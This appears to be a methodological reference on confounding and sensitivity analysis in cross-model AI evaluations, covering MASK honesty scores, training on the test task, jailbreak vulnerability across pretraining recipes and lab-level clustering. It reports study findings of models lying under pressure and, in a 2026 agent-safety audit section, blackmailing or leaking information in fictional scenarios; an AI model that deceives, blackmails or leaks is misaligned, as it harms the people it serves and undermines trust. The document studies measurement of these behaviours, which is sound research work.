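A reader commenting on a forum post that announced *The MASK Benchmark* proposed counting only definite answers, and calculated that this weakens the correlation between accuracy and honesty from −0.72 to −0.57. One of the researchers replied that dropping cases may make the comparison between models unfair, because each model is then judged on different examples. A small model would be judged mainly on propositions about well-known facts.

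Whether to adjust for knowledge depends on the question. Knowledge is a mediator here, because scale gives a model more beliefs and therefore more opportunities to lie. An estimate of how often a larger model will lie in practice should include those opportunities, but an estimate of whether it is more willing to say what it believes to be false should adjust for them.

The choice of prompts may also have affected the trend. According to Scale Labs, contributors wrote their prompts against seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models. The filtering rules kept only prompts that had led a model to give a deceptive answer. These prompts may elicit more lies from models like those seven than from older or much smaller ones. The one close comparison available shows little sign of this. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not among the seven, lied about as often (44.9%)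 as Llama 3.1 70B (43.5%), which was. However, the two models are so similar that a prompt selected for one may work equally well on the other.

### Less honest, or merely no more honest

Because the correlation varies with the measure, the forum post says that its writers are "not confident that models become less honest with scale", only that honesty does not improve. A confounder could overturn this weaker claim only by hiding an improvement in honesty with scale.

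If the smallest benefit worth knowing about is an adjusted estimate of +0.2, bias would have to shift the estimate of −0.60 by 0.8, which is a third more than its size. Multiplying f by 1.33 in the formula for the robustness value gives 0.62, so a hidden factor would have to explain 62% of the variance in compute and 62% of the variance in honesty that compute doesn't explain. On the original measure, the claim that scale does not improve honesty is therefore more robust than the claim that scale reduces it.

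On the strictest measure, where the correlation is about zero, a factor that explained only 18% of the variance in both compute and lying rates could hide the same benefit. The developer alone explains more than 18% of the variance in lying rates, but its share of the variance in compute is unknown. Switching between two defensible ways of scoring a lie changes the required strength from 62% to 18%, even though the models and their possible confounders stay the same.

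## A training practice that explained newer models' lead

Researchers rarely find out whether a hidden factor strong enough to explain away a finding really existed, but Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Newer language models in their sample scored higher than older ones with equal training compute. The researchers suspected that a training practice explained the gap, and they tested this by applying the practice to every model. The finding is about capability, not safety, but it lets us compare what a sensitivity analysis would have suggested beforehand with what the experiment showed.

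### The lead at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

C is the pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constant r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c marks the amount of compute below which models do no better than chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The standard errors treat each model family as one group.

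Newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and both differences were statistically significant. Developers seemed to have learned to get more ability out of the same compute.

The suspected practice is training on the test task, or using knowledge of the benchmark tasks during training. It differs from contamination, where the training data contains the test questions themselves. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining data, and the StableLM 2 developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly based on benchmark results. Technical reports began to mention such choices in late 2023, so the researchers divided older models from newer ones at that point. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*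 (2025) later introduced an explicit method for this, which ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

### The same training for every model

Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, so nobody could measure the practice directly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, and the one on MMLU now slightly favoured the older models. Older models gained a lot from the training and newer ones gained little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already received most of it.

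The training settings might have suited the older models better. To check this, the researchers gave each newer model the learning rate that worked best for it on MMLU and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models then led by only half a point.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the lead. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model that had at least as much compute as the smallest newer one, using the task data, and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the gaps to 0.6 points. Differences in pretraining cannot explain the recreated lead, because each copy has the same pretraining as its original. In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, they had instead split the older models at random into a tuned and an untuned group, and the tuned group led by similar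 margins (9.2 and 19.4 points).

The recreated gaps prove that the practice can produce a lead of this size, but not that the newer models were trained this way. The evidence that they were comes from the technical reports and the small benefit these models got from fine-tuning.

### What a sensitivity analysis would have said

Dividing newer models' lead by the effect of the practice, taken here to be the recreated gap, gives the difference in use that would explain the whole lead. By this reference's calculation, the practice would have to be 85 percentage points more common among newer models to explain their lead on MMLU (7.3 / 8.6) and 86 points more common to explain it on GSM8K (19.1 / 22.3). This would be the case if 19 of the 22 newer models on the published list had used the practice and none of the 34 older ones had.

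Before the experiment, such a factor would have seemed extreme, because it would explain about 79% of the variance in whether a model is new or old. Compute, the obvious measured variable for comparison, explains only about 9%. A rough reconstruction for this reference, based on the model list, the gap and the fit of the regression, puts the robustness value for MMLU between 40% and 65%. A hidden factor related to the training period only as weakly as compute could not have explained away the lead, even if it had accounted for all the remaining variance in scores, so an analyst who relied on this comparison would have called the finding robust.

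The conclusion would have been wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. A factor that explains 79% of the variance in the exposure needs to explain only 7% to 31% of the remaining variance in scores, depending on the robustness value. The mistake would have been to consider such a close association with the exposure implausible. Developers read each other's reports and adopt new methods at around the same time, so many practices divide models neatly into old and new. Compute is a poor guide to how closely these practices follow the date, because every developer builds both small and large models in every period.

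The same could happen with model size if most developers reserved a post-training method for their larger models. A robustness value of 52%, like the one for the correlation between compute and honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*, would then offer little protection against confounding. Reading the technical reports would have been more useful here than comparing the threshold with compute, because the reports named the practice.

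### Negative controls

Epidemiologists also look for hidden confounding with negative controls. A negative control outcome is one that the exposure cannot affect but the suspected confounder can. For example, if people vaccinated against flu also die less often in summer, when there is hardly any flu, they were probably healthier to begin with.

The reverse test uses an outcome that the suspected factor cannot affect but the rival explanation can. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran this test on ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Both normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. MMLU instead lists all four options, and the model picks one. Practice with multiple-choice questions should help only with MMLU's format, whereas greater knowledge should help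 with both.

| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format | Gap as multiple choice | Gap as multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models had almost no lead until the researchers recast the questions as multiple choice. Changing MMLU from multiple choice to cloze reduced the gap from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models therefore seem to be better at multiple choice without knowing much more. The result is also evidence against contamination, since a model that had memorised the answers should do well in either format. Cloze scores rise more smoothly with compute than multiple-choice scores do, which suggests they are sensitive enough to pick up a real lead.

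This test says nothing about GSM8K, which is not multiple choice. The evidence there comes only from the fine-tuning experiments.

Some safety findings could be tested in the same way. The weapons-knowledge test WMDP is multiple choice, so part of its strong correlation with capability may reflect skill at the format. Researchers could check this by scoring WMDP in cloze format. For the correlation between compute and lying under pressure, a conventional negative control would be a trait that developers choose regardless of model size, such as how a model words its refusals. If that trait also correlated with compute, differences between developers would be a likely source of both correlations.

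### Confounder or mediator

The paper's title says that the practice confounds evaluation, but its causal appendix treats the practice as a mediator, where the training date affects a model's compute and how much it trains on the test task, and all three affect its score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the scores after fine-tuning to estimate the date's direct effect, and used how much fine-tuning changed each score to estimate the date's effect through the practice.

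| Effect of being a newer model | MMLU (standard error) | GSM8K (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Through training on the test task | 7.1 points (1.8) | 16.8 points (3.2) |
| Direct | −0.4 points (0.9) | 0.0 points (3.2) |

The estimates assume that the fine-tuning prepared all models equally, to the point where more task data would not help. The estimated direct effect on GSM8K is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that extends about 6 points in either direction, so newer models may still have a modest lead for other reasons.

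Whether the practice is a mediator or a confounder depends on the question. It is a mediator if the question is whether a newer model will score higher, so its contribution should count as part of the effect. If the question is whether better architectures or richer data made newer models more capable, the practice is a confounder and its contribution should be removed, because those improvements arrived in the same period as the practice but did not cause it.

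The confounding is clearer when models are compared by the language of their training data. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU and 12.5 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English. After the same fine-tuning, the gaps were about one point. Including Chinese text is unlikely to lead a developer to train on the test task, so training on the test task is a confounder here. It also distorted comparisons between model families. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly better than Llama 2, and Pythia seemed no better than guessing. Afterward, all three followed similar trend lines.

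### Where equal training falls short

On five harder benchmarks, newer models also led at equal compute, and the same fine-tuning did not always remove the gap. It nearly disappeared on GPQA and MuSR, but fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. The remaining gaps could reflect real progress or poorly matched training data. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

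The choice of data matters even more for reasoning. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They use reinforcement learning to train the model first on that question, then on the benchmark's own questions, treating its most frequent answer to each as correct.

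Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason. In the published results, these versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After equal preparation the average lead almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage. Models did almost equally well on a half of MATH500 that they had not practised on, which is evidence against overfitting to the practice questions.

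The method does not transfer to most safety scores. Giving every model the same practice makes capability comparisons fairer because those benchmarks are meant to measure what a model can do, whereas a test of lying or sycophancy is meant to measure what a model tends to do as released. If researchers fine-tuned every model on honest answers and the differences in lying disappeared, they would have overwritten the behaviour they wanted to explain. They would know that training can change honesty, but not why the released models differed. Researchers would learn more by trying to recreate the difference, giving copies of the same models the post-training that might have caused it.

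### Design choices in 92 base models

Another approach is to record the training recipes of many models and see how well they predict scores. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) recorded details of the architecture of 92 open base models, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters, and the shares of web text, code, books and other sources in their pretraining data. Many developers publish only part of this information, so the researchers also had each model write thousands of texts from an empty prompt and classified the results. The share of web-like text in this output correlated at 0.92 with the share in the pretraining data.

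For each of 12 benchmarks, they trained one statistical model to predict scores from size and number of training tokens alone, and another that could also use the recipe. The second model's average error was 3% to 28% lower, depending on the benchmark. They selected the features on the same 92 models, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. Models from one family also share a recipe, so a feature such as the proportion of code may partly act as a label for the family.

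TruthfulQA, which *Safetywashing* counts as a safety benchmark, is among the 12. Adding the recipe reduced the average error from 2.75 to 2.29 points, and models that produced more web-like text scored lower. Liu and colleagues tested this by pretraining small models with different shares of web text. More web text generally worsened TruthfulQA performance, although on one measure the model with 50% did slightly better than the one with 30%.

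By this reference's rough calculation, an error reduction of that size means that the recipe explains about 31% of the variance in TruthfulQA scores that scale leaves unexplained. *Safetywashing* found a correlation of 0.831 between the same benchmark and compute. To account for that correlation, a factor that affected scores as strongly as the recipe would have to explain about 88% of the variance in compute. The comparison is loose because the models in *Safetywashing* are chat models, but it illustrates how a sensitivity analysis can use the 92 models to estimate how strongly recipes affect the outcome.

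The fall in prediction error does not show how closely recipes follow scale. The results may also be weak evidence about other safety scores, because Liu and colleagues excluded models with post-training and did not set out to study safety.

### The base model as a common cause

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) adjust for pretraining as a whole instead of describing it in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They analysed more than 1,500 models, mostly fine-tuned versions of a few popular base models, on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. A strong base model raises all the capabilities of its fine-tuned versions, so they treat the base model as a common confounder and look for causal links among versions of the same base.

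The base model affected the pattern of the scores as well as their level. The researchers applied principal component analysis separately to the versions of each of eight base models. Five groups had nearly the same main components, while the versions of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B had clearly different ones. A single capability score calculated across all models, like the one in *Safetywashing*, may therefore summarise some families better than others.

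For four of the base models, Jin and colleagues found that the data fitted well with a chain in which general reasoning affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics. They tested the second link by fine-tuning base models on instruction following alone, and the results supported it for Qwen but not for Llama. Accuracy on hard mathematical problems rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B. For Llama-3-8B it stayed at 5%, even though instruction following improved from 12% to 50%.

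Jin and colleagues state that their causal conclusions apply only to those four base models. When they added two more, the link from general reasoning to instruction following was sensitive to the choice of base models, but the link from general reasoning to mathematics remained.

None of the six benchmarks measures safety, but the design could be used for a safety score. Versions of one base model share pretraining data and compute, so neither can confound a correlation between, say, mathematical ability and refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning choices could still confound it, for instance if developers remove refusals from the same versions that they train hardest on mathematics. The design also cannot estimate the effect of scale, because all versions are the same size as the base model.

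## How strongly training recipes affect jailbreak resistance

The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues measures how much pretraining data changes a safety outcome when all models have the same compute. To judge whether training recipes could explain away a cross-model correlation, a researcher also needs to know how closely recipes follow compute, which the experiment cannot measure.

### 150 models with equal compute

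Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a source of text plus the choices made in filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing it with other text. A training recipe also includes post-training. For each data recipe, the collection has three models with a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The three differ only in their pretraining seed, which fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, using the same method and safety data but a different order of examples each time.

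Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 prompts 20 times. Every prompt disguised a harmful request, and another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. A model's vulnerability is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals, averaged over the prompts.

Because each recipe has several models, Chang and colleagues could divide the variance in vulnerability among three sources:

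| Source of the difference | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run with the same recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

Two standard deviations roughly reproduce the first share in the table. By the judge's labels, the averages of the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and individual models had a standard deviation of 3.44 points around their recipe's average. The recipe's share is then 3.5² / (3.5² + 3.44²), or 51%. The table's 49% comes from rates that the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

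Two of the researchers labelled 383 responses by hand and counted 30% as non-refusals, while the judge counted 55% of the same responses. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the average vulnerability from 52.8% to 27.8%. The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often for every recipe, but the hand-labelled sample had about 16 responses per recipe, too few to test that. If the judge misreads some recipes' models more than others', part of the 49% is measurement error.

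The interval for the recipe's share is wide because there are only 25 recipes, and many are variants of the same few source datasets. Even at the middle of the interval, chance accounts for much of the variation. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong in 23.4% of cases. Most cross-model studies also have only one model per recipe, since developers rarely release two runs of the same recipe.

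### Differences due to chance

The other half of the variance comes from the starting weights, the order of the data and tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the new versions were vulnerable to noticeably different prompts. Success rates across prompts correlated at 0.844 between runs with the same seed, barely above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. For two post-trained copies of one run, the correlation was 0.985. Much of the difference between runs therefore comes from factors that nobody could record as a variable.

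Chance differences of this kind add noise that weakens a cross-model correlation, but they cannot confound it, because there is no reason to expect them to vary with compute. The exception is when a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the safest. If richer developers can afford more attempts, chance differences among the released models become correlated with compute.

The training recipe affects how many jailbreak prompts succeed much more than which ones succeed. Across prompts, models with different recipes correlated almost as closely (0.779) as different runs of one recipe (0.811). This is compatible with the recipe's 49% share because a correlation across prompts ignores each model's average vulnerability. One model can be more vulnerable than another to every prompt and still correlate perfectly with it.

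A safety test that uses only a few kinds of attack mixes the effect of the training recipe with chance differences between runs. Some of the prompts combined a harmful request with one of 91 standard attack templates. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on a copy with another post-training seed in 67% of comparisons, but on another run of the same recipe in only 27%. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in about a quarter of comparisons with another run of the same recipe. A score based on one template therefore depends a good deal on luck, and an average over many templates should reflect the recipe better.

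### Comparing a hidden factor with a measured one

Benchmarking a confounder means judging how strong it could plausibly be by comparing it with a measured variable. Cinelli and Hazlett do this by asking how much bias a hidden factor could cause if it were k times as strong as a measured variable. Their example examines how being injured in an attack on one's village during the war in Darfur affects a person's attitude to peace. Attackers had little information about individuals within a village, but they targeted women for sexual violence. A researcher could therefore argue that no hidden factor is likely to predict injury better than gender does, and calculate the bias from a factor that predicts it equally well.

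The number k is the share of variance that the hidden factor explains divided by the share that the measured variable explains. The exposure and the outcome each have their own k. Cinelli and colleagues warn that putting the measured variable's own shares into the bias formula can seriously underestimate the bias.

Suppose that release date explains 20% of the variance in compute, and 20% of the variance in honesty that compute leaves unexplained. A hidden factor is exactly as strong and unrelated to the date. Once a regression accounts for the date, only 80% of the variance in compute remains, so the hidden factor explains a larger share of it:

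R²_E = k × s / (1 − s) = 1 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%

Here s is the share of compute that the date explains. The outcome's share rises even more because compute is a collider, meaning a common effect of the date and the hidden factor. If both raise compute, a recent model with only average compute probably has a low value of the hidden factor, so the date and the hidden factor become negatively correlated among models with equal compute. Allowing for this correlation, the hidden factor could explain up to 42% of the remaining variance in honesty. By this reference's calculation, the resulting bias is 1.7 times as large as the bias from entering 20% for both shares.

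The same method works for a group of variables, which suits training recipes because they consist of many choices. But the benchmark has to vary at the same level as the exposure. Strezhnev illustrates this with a study of whether people in US counties more exposed to rising sea levels support climate policy more. Individual party identification is a poor benchmark there because it also varies within counties, and differences within a county cannot confound a comparison between counties. He therefore recommends adding each county's average party identification to the regression and using that average as the benchmark.

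In the jailbreak experiment, the data recipe is a suitable benchmark because it differs between models. The choice of attack strongly affects whether a particular response is a refusal, but every model received the same attacks, so this choice cannot confound a comparison of models and would be a poor benchmark.

### Building the benchmark into the analysis

Researchers usually calculate the required strength first and look for a benchmark afterwards. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, object that they sometimes fail to justify their choice of benchmark and rarely account for the uncertainty in it. They propose including the benchmark in the assumption itself:

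unmeasured confounding ≤ Γ × measured confounding

One way to measure confounding is to see how far the estimate moves when the regression omits a measured variable. In the first persuasion study, the slope was 2.54 points per tenfold increase in compute when the regression included model family and 2.20 when it did not, so the measured confounding is 0.34 points. Unmeasured confounding would have to be about 7.5 times as large (2.54 / 0.34) to bring the slope to zero.

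The Γ of 7.5 is high partly because model family had a modest influence in a sample with only two families, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. McClean and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can abuse the method by choosing a weak benchmark to make Γ look large. They also note that omitting one variable at a time can mislead when several are similar, because the remaining ones capture much of the same influence. This is likely with AI models. Their developer, release date and post-training overlap so much that researchers should omit them together.

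Accounting for uncertainty in the benchmark can make a finding look more or less robust. If the benchmark might be much stronger than estimated, a hidden factor of the same strength could explain more of the finding, so the finding looks less robust. It looks more robust if the benchmark might be much weaker.

### Applying the 49% to honesty

The MASK correlation between compute and honesty has no measured confounder to serve as a benchmark, so one has to come from outside. A hidden factor explains away that correlation when

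R²_O × R²_E / (1 − R²_E) = f² = 0.56

where R²_E is the factor's share of the variance in compute and R²_O its share of the variance in honesty that compute leaves unexplained. The jailbreak experiment gives a possible value for R²_O. Since all 150 models have the same compute, the data recipe's 49% is already a share of the variance that compute does not explain.

When R²_O is 0.49, R²_E / (1 − R²_E) has to equal 0.56 / 0.49, or 1.14, so R²_E is 0.53. A factor that affected honesty as strongly as the data recipe affects jailbreak resistance would have to explain 53% of the variance in compute, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.73. The table gives this reference's calculations for other strengths.

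| Share of the remaining outcome variance | Where the share comes from | Required share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Lower end of the recipe's interval | 82% |
| 40% | Developer's share of lying rates in MASK | 58% |
| 49% | Estimate for the recipe | 53% |
| 70% | Upper end of the recipe's interval | 44% |
| 100% | Extreme scenario | 36% |

The extreme scenario assumes that a confounder explains all of the remaining variance, which is too pessimistic if chance produces much of the difference between models. The share of variance in lying rates explained by the developer is only approximate, but it is measured on the right outcome and leads to a similar requirement.

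A weaker factor would be enough to make the correlation statistically insignificant. If it explained 49% of the remaining variance in honesty, it would need to explain only about 25% of the variance in compute, even if the 27 models are treated as independent.

### From small models to released ones

A result about refusing jailbreaks may well not hold for lying under pressure. Safety benchmarks measure several things that hardly correlate, and pretraining data may matter more for some than for others. The experiment also used models far smaller than those in MASK. Chang and colleagues repeated some comparisons on models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but they used only one data recipe, so they could not estimate the recipe's share at those sizes.

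All 150 models also received the same kind of post-training. Developers do much of their safety training at this stage, and their methods differ from one another. The full training recipe, including both data and post-training, could therefore explain more of the variance among released models than the data recipe did in the experiment.

Pretraining data alone could explain a much smaller share of the variance among released models, because that share depends on how much else differs between them. After correcting for the judge's errors, average vulnerability ranged only from 24.6% to 34.7% across the recipes, while lying rates in MASK ranged from 13% to 63%. A recipe effect with a standard deviation of 3.5 points accounts for half of the variance when everything else has a standard deviation of only 3.44 points. If other differences between released models had a standard deviation of 12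 points, the same effect would account for about 8%, and a factor of that strength would have to explain 88% of the variance in compute.

DataDecide used the same model size and number of training tokens for every recipe, so recipe and compute are unrelated by design among its 150 models. Whether recipe explains 53% of the variance in compute among released models depends on the choices of developers with different budgets. Researchers need data on those models to find out, although they can avoid part of the question by comparing models within each lab.

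To measure the link between training recipes and compute, a researcher could describe each recipe that developers have disclosed by a few features, then calculate how much of the variation in compute those features explain. The features could include the shares of web text and code, which Liu and colleagues recorded for 92 base models. Using only a few features matters because a separate label for each of 27 recipes, one per model, would explain 100% of the variance in compute even if recipes and compute were unrelated. Even five developer labels assigned at random to 27 models would explain about 15% on average.

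A feature of the recipe causes bias only if it is related to both compute and the outcome. Suppose developers with large budgets train on more code, while honesty depends on the amount of web text. A recipe description that includes both features could then explain much of the variance in compute and in honesty without confounding their correlation. The 53% is therefore a minimum for a factor of this strength, and meeting it does not prove that the recipe explains the correlation.

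### Adjusting for an imperfect measure

If recipe features do follow compute, adjusting for them can remove less confounding than it seems to, because recorded features are imperfect measures of what developers did. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, compare two invented studies with similar estimates (3.5 and 3.3) and almost equal robustness values (83% and 84%). The measured variable predicts the exposure much more strongly in the first study than in the second.

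They argue that the first study deserves less confidence if the measured variable is a noisy stand-in for a hidden confounder. When the stand-in is related to the exposure only through the confounder, a strong relation means that the confounder itself is closely related to the exposure. The part of the confounder that the stand-in misses can then still cause a large bias:

remaining bias = γ × v × b / (variance of the exposure that the stand-in leaves unexplained)

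Here γ is the confounder's effect on the outcome, v is the variance of the error in the stand-in, and b is the slope of the exposure on the stand-in. γ and v are usually unknown, but a researcher can calculate b and the unexplained variance from the data and compare them between studies.

Dalal and colleagues apply this to smoking, using American health surveys. In 1971–74, age, race, education and income relative to the poverty line only weakly predicted who smoked. Given a smoker and a non-smoker of the same sex, a statistical model using these factors would identify the smoker 61% of the time for men and 65% for women, compared with 50% by guessing. By 2015–16, the figure was about 70% for both sexes, and smoking was more closely associated with poverty. The researchers conclude that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer are more vulnerable to confounding by social status when they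 use recent rather than older data.

Liu and colleagues estimated each model's share of web text from the model's own writing, and the estimates correlated at 0.92 with the true shares. This reference's own calculations apply the formula to that correlation, assuming that the true share affects honesty and that the error in the estimate is unrelated to compute. If the true share correlates at 0.3 with compute, adjusting for the estimate removes 83% of the bias. If it correlates at 0.9, adjusting removes only 51%, so adjustment works least well where confounding is strongest.

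The formula holds only if the stand-in does not affect the exposure and shares no cause with it other than the confounder. An estimate based on a model's own writing may come close to meeting these conditions. Release date and developer identity do not, because both affect compute directly. Computing power gets cheaper over time, and a developer's budget limits how much it can buy, whatever recipe it uses.

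## Capability and misalignment within and between labs

Comparing models from the same lab controls for differences between labs, including differences in training recipes, without having to measure them. The data in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the 2026 audit of agent-safety tests, allow this comparison for blackmail and leaking. Across labs, more capable models blackmailed and leaked somewhat more. Within labs, the relationship was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and each lab had too few models to settle whether capability matters.

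### From 21 models to 40

The researchers measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. To measure misalignment, they had each model make 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. The safety score is the share of decisions in which the model did neither. Mistral-Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%.

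Across 21 models, capability had a Spearman correlation of −0.44 with this safety score (95% interval −0.85 to 0.09). When the researchers added 19 models in July 2026, the correlation weakened to −0.16 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.22).

Capability correlated with safety at +0.54 among the first batch of six new models and at +0.01 among the second batch of 13. Before testing the second batch, the researchers predicted that the correlation for all models together would lie between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but the interval included −0.44. The combined sample contains the 21 models that prompted the follow-up, so it is not an independent test.

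A change in the mix of labs doesn't explain the weaker correlation. When the researchers drew 21 models at a time from the larger sample, keeping the original mix of labs, the median correlation was −0.17. Newer generations of models may behave differently, but the interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, so there may have been no change.

By this reference's calculation, the robustness value (the share of variance in both capability and misalignment that a hidden factor must explain to reduce the correlation to zero) is 38% for the correlation of −0.44 and 15% for −0.16. These figures matter little here because both intervals include zero, so chance could have produced either correlation without any confounder.

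### Correlations within each lab

Six labs had at least four models in the larger sample. A positive correlation in the table means the lab's more capable models were safer. The jailbreak score is a separate measure, based on 50 forbidden requests under each of three jailbreak templates.

| Lab | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
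| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | 30 | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The individual values are very uncertain. Four models in random order would produce Mistral's perfect reverse ranking an average of once in 24 tries. Anthropic's models scored close to the maximum, so their ranking depends on small differences.

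The averages are uncertain too. By this reference's calculation, the weighted average would have a standard error of about 0.20 if capability and safety were unrelated within every lab. An average of −0.14 is compatible with no relationship and also with one as strong as −0.44. It is close to the correlation of −0.16 across all 40 models, so there is no sign that differences between labs produced the overall correlation.

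The labs differ in safety even after adjusting for capability. Among the seven labs with at least three models each, the lab accounted for 51% of the remaining variance in avoiding blackmail and leaks and 67% of that in jailbreak safety. If the scores were assigned to the labs at random, the lab would still account for about 19%. Effect sizes that correct for this are 0.34 and 0.57. When one lab at a time was left out, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreak safety.

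For example, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar capability scores, but they avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. MMLU and GPQA mostly test knowledge, so these models may differ in how well they plan or use tools. The effect sizes describe these particular models, and the researchers do not claim that the lab causes the differences.

An unmeasured difference between labs could still have distorted the original correlation. If it explained 34% of the variance in capability, and 34% of the variance in safety that capability leaves unexplained, it would account for about 85% of the −0.44 correlation, by this reference's calculation. It is unknown whether the labs' safety training followed capability that closely.

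### Why models from one lab are not independent

Models from one lab often share a base model, training data and post-training methods, and the same staff make many of the decisions. If one model is unusually safe for its capability, the lab's next model probably is too.

In *Libra-Leaderboard*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested 26 models from 14 organisations on 57 safety datasets. Models from the same organisation had more similar results across the tasks than models from different ones. They suggest that safety may depend more on training data than on other factors, because an organisation's models probably share data but differ in size. However, those models usually share post-training as well, which could also explain the similarity.

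Several bilingual models from different Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Yi, also clustered together. Treating labs as independent may therefore still overstate how much information a sample contains.

The honesty correlation from *The MASK Benchmark* illustrates what is at stake. It was −0.60 across 27 models from five families. If the 27 models were independent, the t-statistic would be 3.74, far above the 2.06 needed for significance at the 5% level. Suppose instead that the same correlation rested on five independent families, with one data point each:

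t = 0.599 × √(3 / (1 − 0.599²)) = 1.30

With five data points, t would have to reach 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level, and this correlation would fall short even without adjusting for a confounder. Its robustness value would still be 52%, because that depends only on the size of the correlation. A correlation can therefore have a high robustness value and still be plausibly due to chance.

The truth lies between five and 27. For families of equal size, a standard approximation is

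effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c × h)

In this formula, n is the number of models and m is the average number per family. The term c is the share of the variance in compute that lies between families, and h is the same share for the part of honesty that compute doesn't explain. With 27 models in five families, m is 5.4. If c and h are both 0.3, the sample is equivalent to about 19 independent models, and if both are 0.6, about 10. A correlation of 0.60 needs at least 12 independent models to be significant, so it would remain significant if similarity within families were moderate, but not if it were strong. These calculations are original to this reference, and the values of c and h are invented.

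### Clustered errors, omitted labs and fixed effects

Researchers have several ways to take labs into account, and they solve different problems. Clustered standard errors change the uncertainty but not the estimate. Let x be a model's distance from the average exposure and e its distance from the fitted line. The clustered standard error of the slope is

√(Σ over labs of (Σ within lab of x × e)²) / Σx²

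The formula adds up the products within each lab, then squares each lab's total. Errors that point the same way for all of a lab's models therefore count as one large error instead of several small ones that partly cancel out.

Clustering standard errors by lab works well only with many labs. In the invented example with two labs and six models, the products happen to sum to zero within each lab, so the clustered standard error is zero. A completely confounded slope of 5.1 would therefore appear perfectly precise, while the ordinary standard error is 1.4. Clustered standard errors are rarely this far off in real samples, but they tend to be too small when there are only five to ten labs, as is common in cross-model studies.

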